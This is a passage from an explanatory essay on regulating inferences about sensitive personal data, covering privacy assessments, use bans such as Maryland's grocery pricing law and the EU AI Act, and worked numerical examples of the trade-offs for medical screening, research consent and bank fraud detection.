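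The assessor needs only rough categories of likelihood and severity, but that makes it easy to reach a convenient answer. The shop could rate both as "low" because its typical customer has no flag. It also can't assess a use that nobody has thought of or a clue that only a customer's neighbour knows. A company may then treat the completed form as proof that its data are safe.

An assessment is still useful if it records the evidence and what the company left out, because a regulator can compare it with what happened later. It also encourages companies to produce the baselines and error rates that the other remedies need. The Digital Omnibus would introduce EU-wide lists of activities that do or do not require an assessment. Digital Watch welcomes the lists but warns that some companies may conclude that anything missing from them is exempt.

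Ogbogu would combine enforceable assessments with "capability-rooted governance", which regulates what a model can infer as well as the data it holds. A regulator would need to measure what a model can infer, such as how often it can infer a pregnancy from a travel request. Regulating this ability is difficult because a model uses much the same skills to understand an ordinary message. Developers can restrict what a model does with the ability, as Huang and colleagues did when they told assistants not to overshare, but the assistants still revealed many secrets.

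### Banning particular uses

A legislature can also ban a use of personal data without estimating any probability. In 2026 Maryland banned grocery shops from using personal data to charge particular shoppers higher prices. A regulator enforcing a rule like this needs to know whether the shop used a customer's data to set her price. It doesn't matter whether the shop's conclusion about her was 17% or 71% likely, or whether it was true.

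Older laws work in the same way. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. The ban covers illnesses in their families, which are facts about one person that others use to infer something about another. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some inferences themselves. Since February 2025, it has generally barred employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices.

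Bans cover only the uses that lawmakers have thought of. The American genetics law doesn't apply to life insurance, so a life insurer can still ask about the illnesses that a health insurer must ignore. Companies can also look for substitutes. A shop that can't raise one customer's price could raise everyone's and send discounts to the others. In the hypothetical case KC and colleagues describe, an insurer could not ask about an old cancer diagnosis, but its software picked up the hospital follow-ups instead.

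Lawmakers can reduce this problem by banning an outcome as well as a method. A regulator could send test shoppers with different profiles into the same shop and compare what they pay after discounts. The gaps in coverage are harder to close, because each new use needs a new law. Lawmakers can still ban the most harmful known uses and require assessments of the rest.

### Costs to medicine, research and fraud detection

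Inferring illness from incomplete evidence is a large part of medicine. Suppose a clinic used the shop's pattern to decide whom to invite for a $20 blood test. It would test 708 people, 588 of them healthy, and find 120 of the 200 who had the condition. The tests would cost $118 for each case found, which could be well worth it if early treatment helps. A rule that banned inferences with a 17% success rate would stop both the clinic and the insurer.

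A broad consent requirement can bias research. Suppose 70% of healthy people agree to share their records but only 50% of people with the condition do. A study of the shop's 10,000 customers would then include 6,860 healthy people and 100 with the condition, so the condition would appear to affect 1.4% of customers instead of 2%. The requirement could also hinder researchers who check for discrimination, because they often need to infer people's ethnicity to find out whether a lender treats groups differently.

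The GDPR has exceptions for medical care and scientific research, so a broad definition of sensitive data mostly means more paperwork for these fields. It affects fraud detection more. The GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, but this is not one of the exceptions for sensitive data. Bank payments can reveal donations to a mosque, union fees or visits to a pharmacy. If all such payments count as sensitive, a bank can check them for fraud only if a specific law permits it or its customers explicitly consent, and a fraudster would refuse.

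A high threshold for accuracy would cause problems here too. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software catches 80% of the frauds while flagging 0.5% of honest payments. Among a million payments, it would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 4,995. Only 14% of the alerts would be right, a lower share than for the shop's flags. That accuracy is acceptable if the bank texts the customer to ask whether she made the payment, but not if it closes her account.

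Rules about use can allow the text message and restrict the closure. They would also have to stop the bank from reusing the data, because another department could use a record of unusual spending to decide which customers to charge more for a loan.
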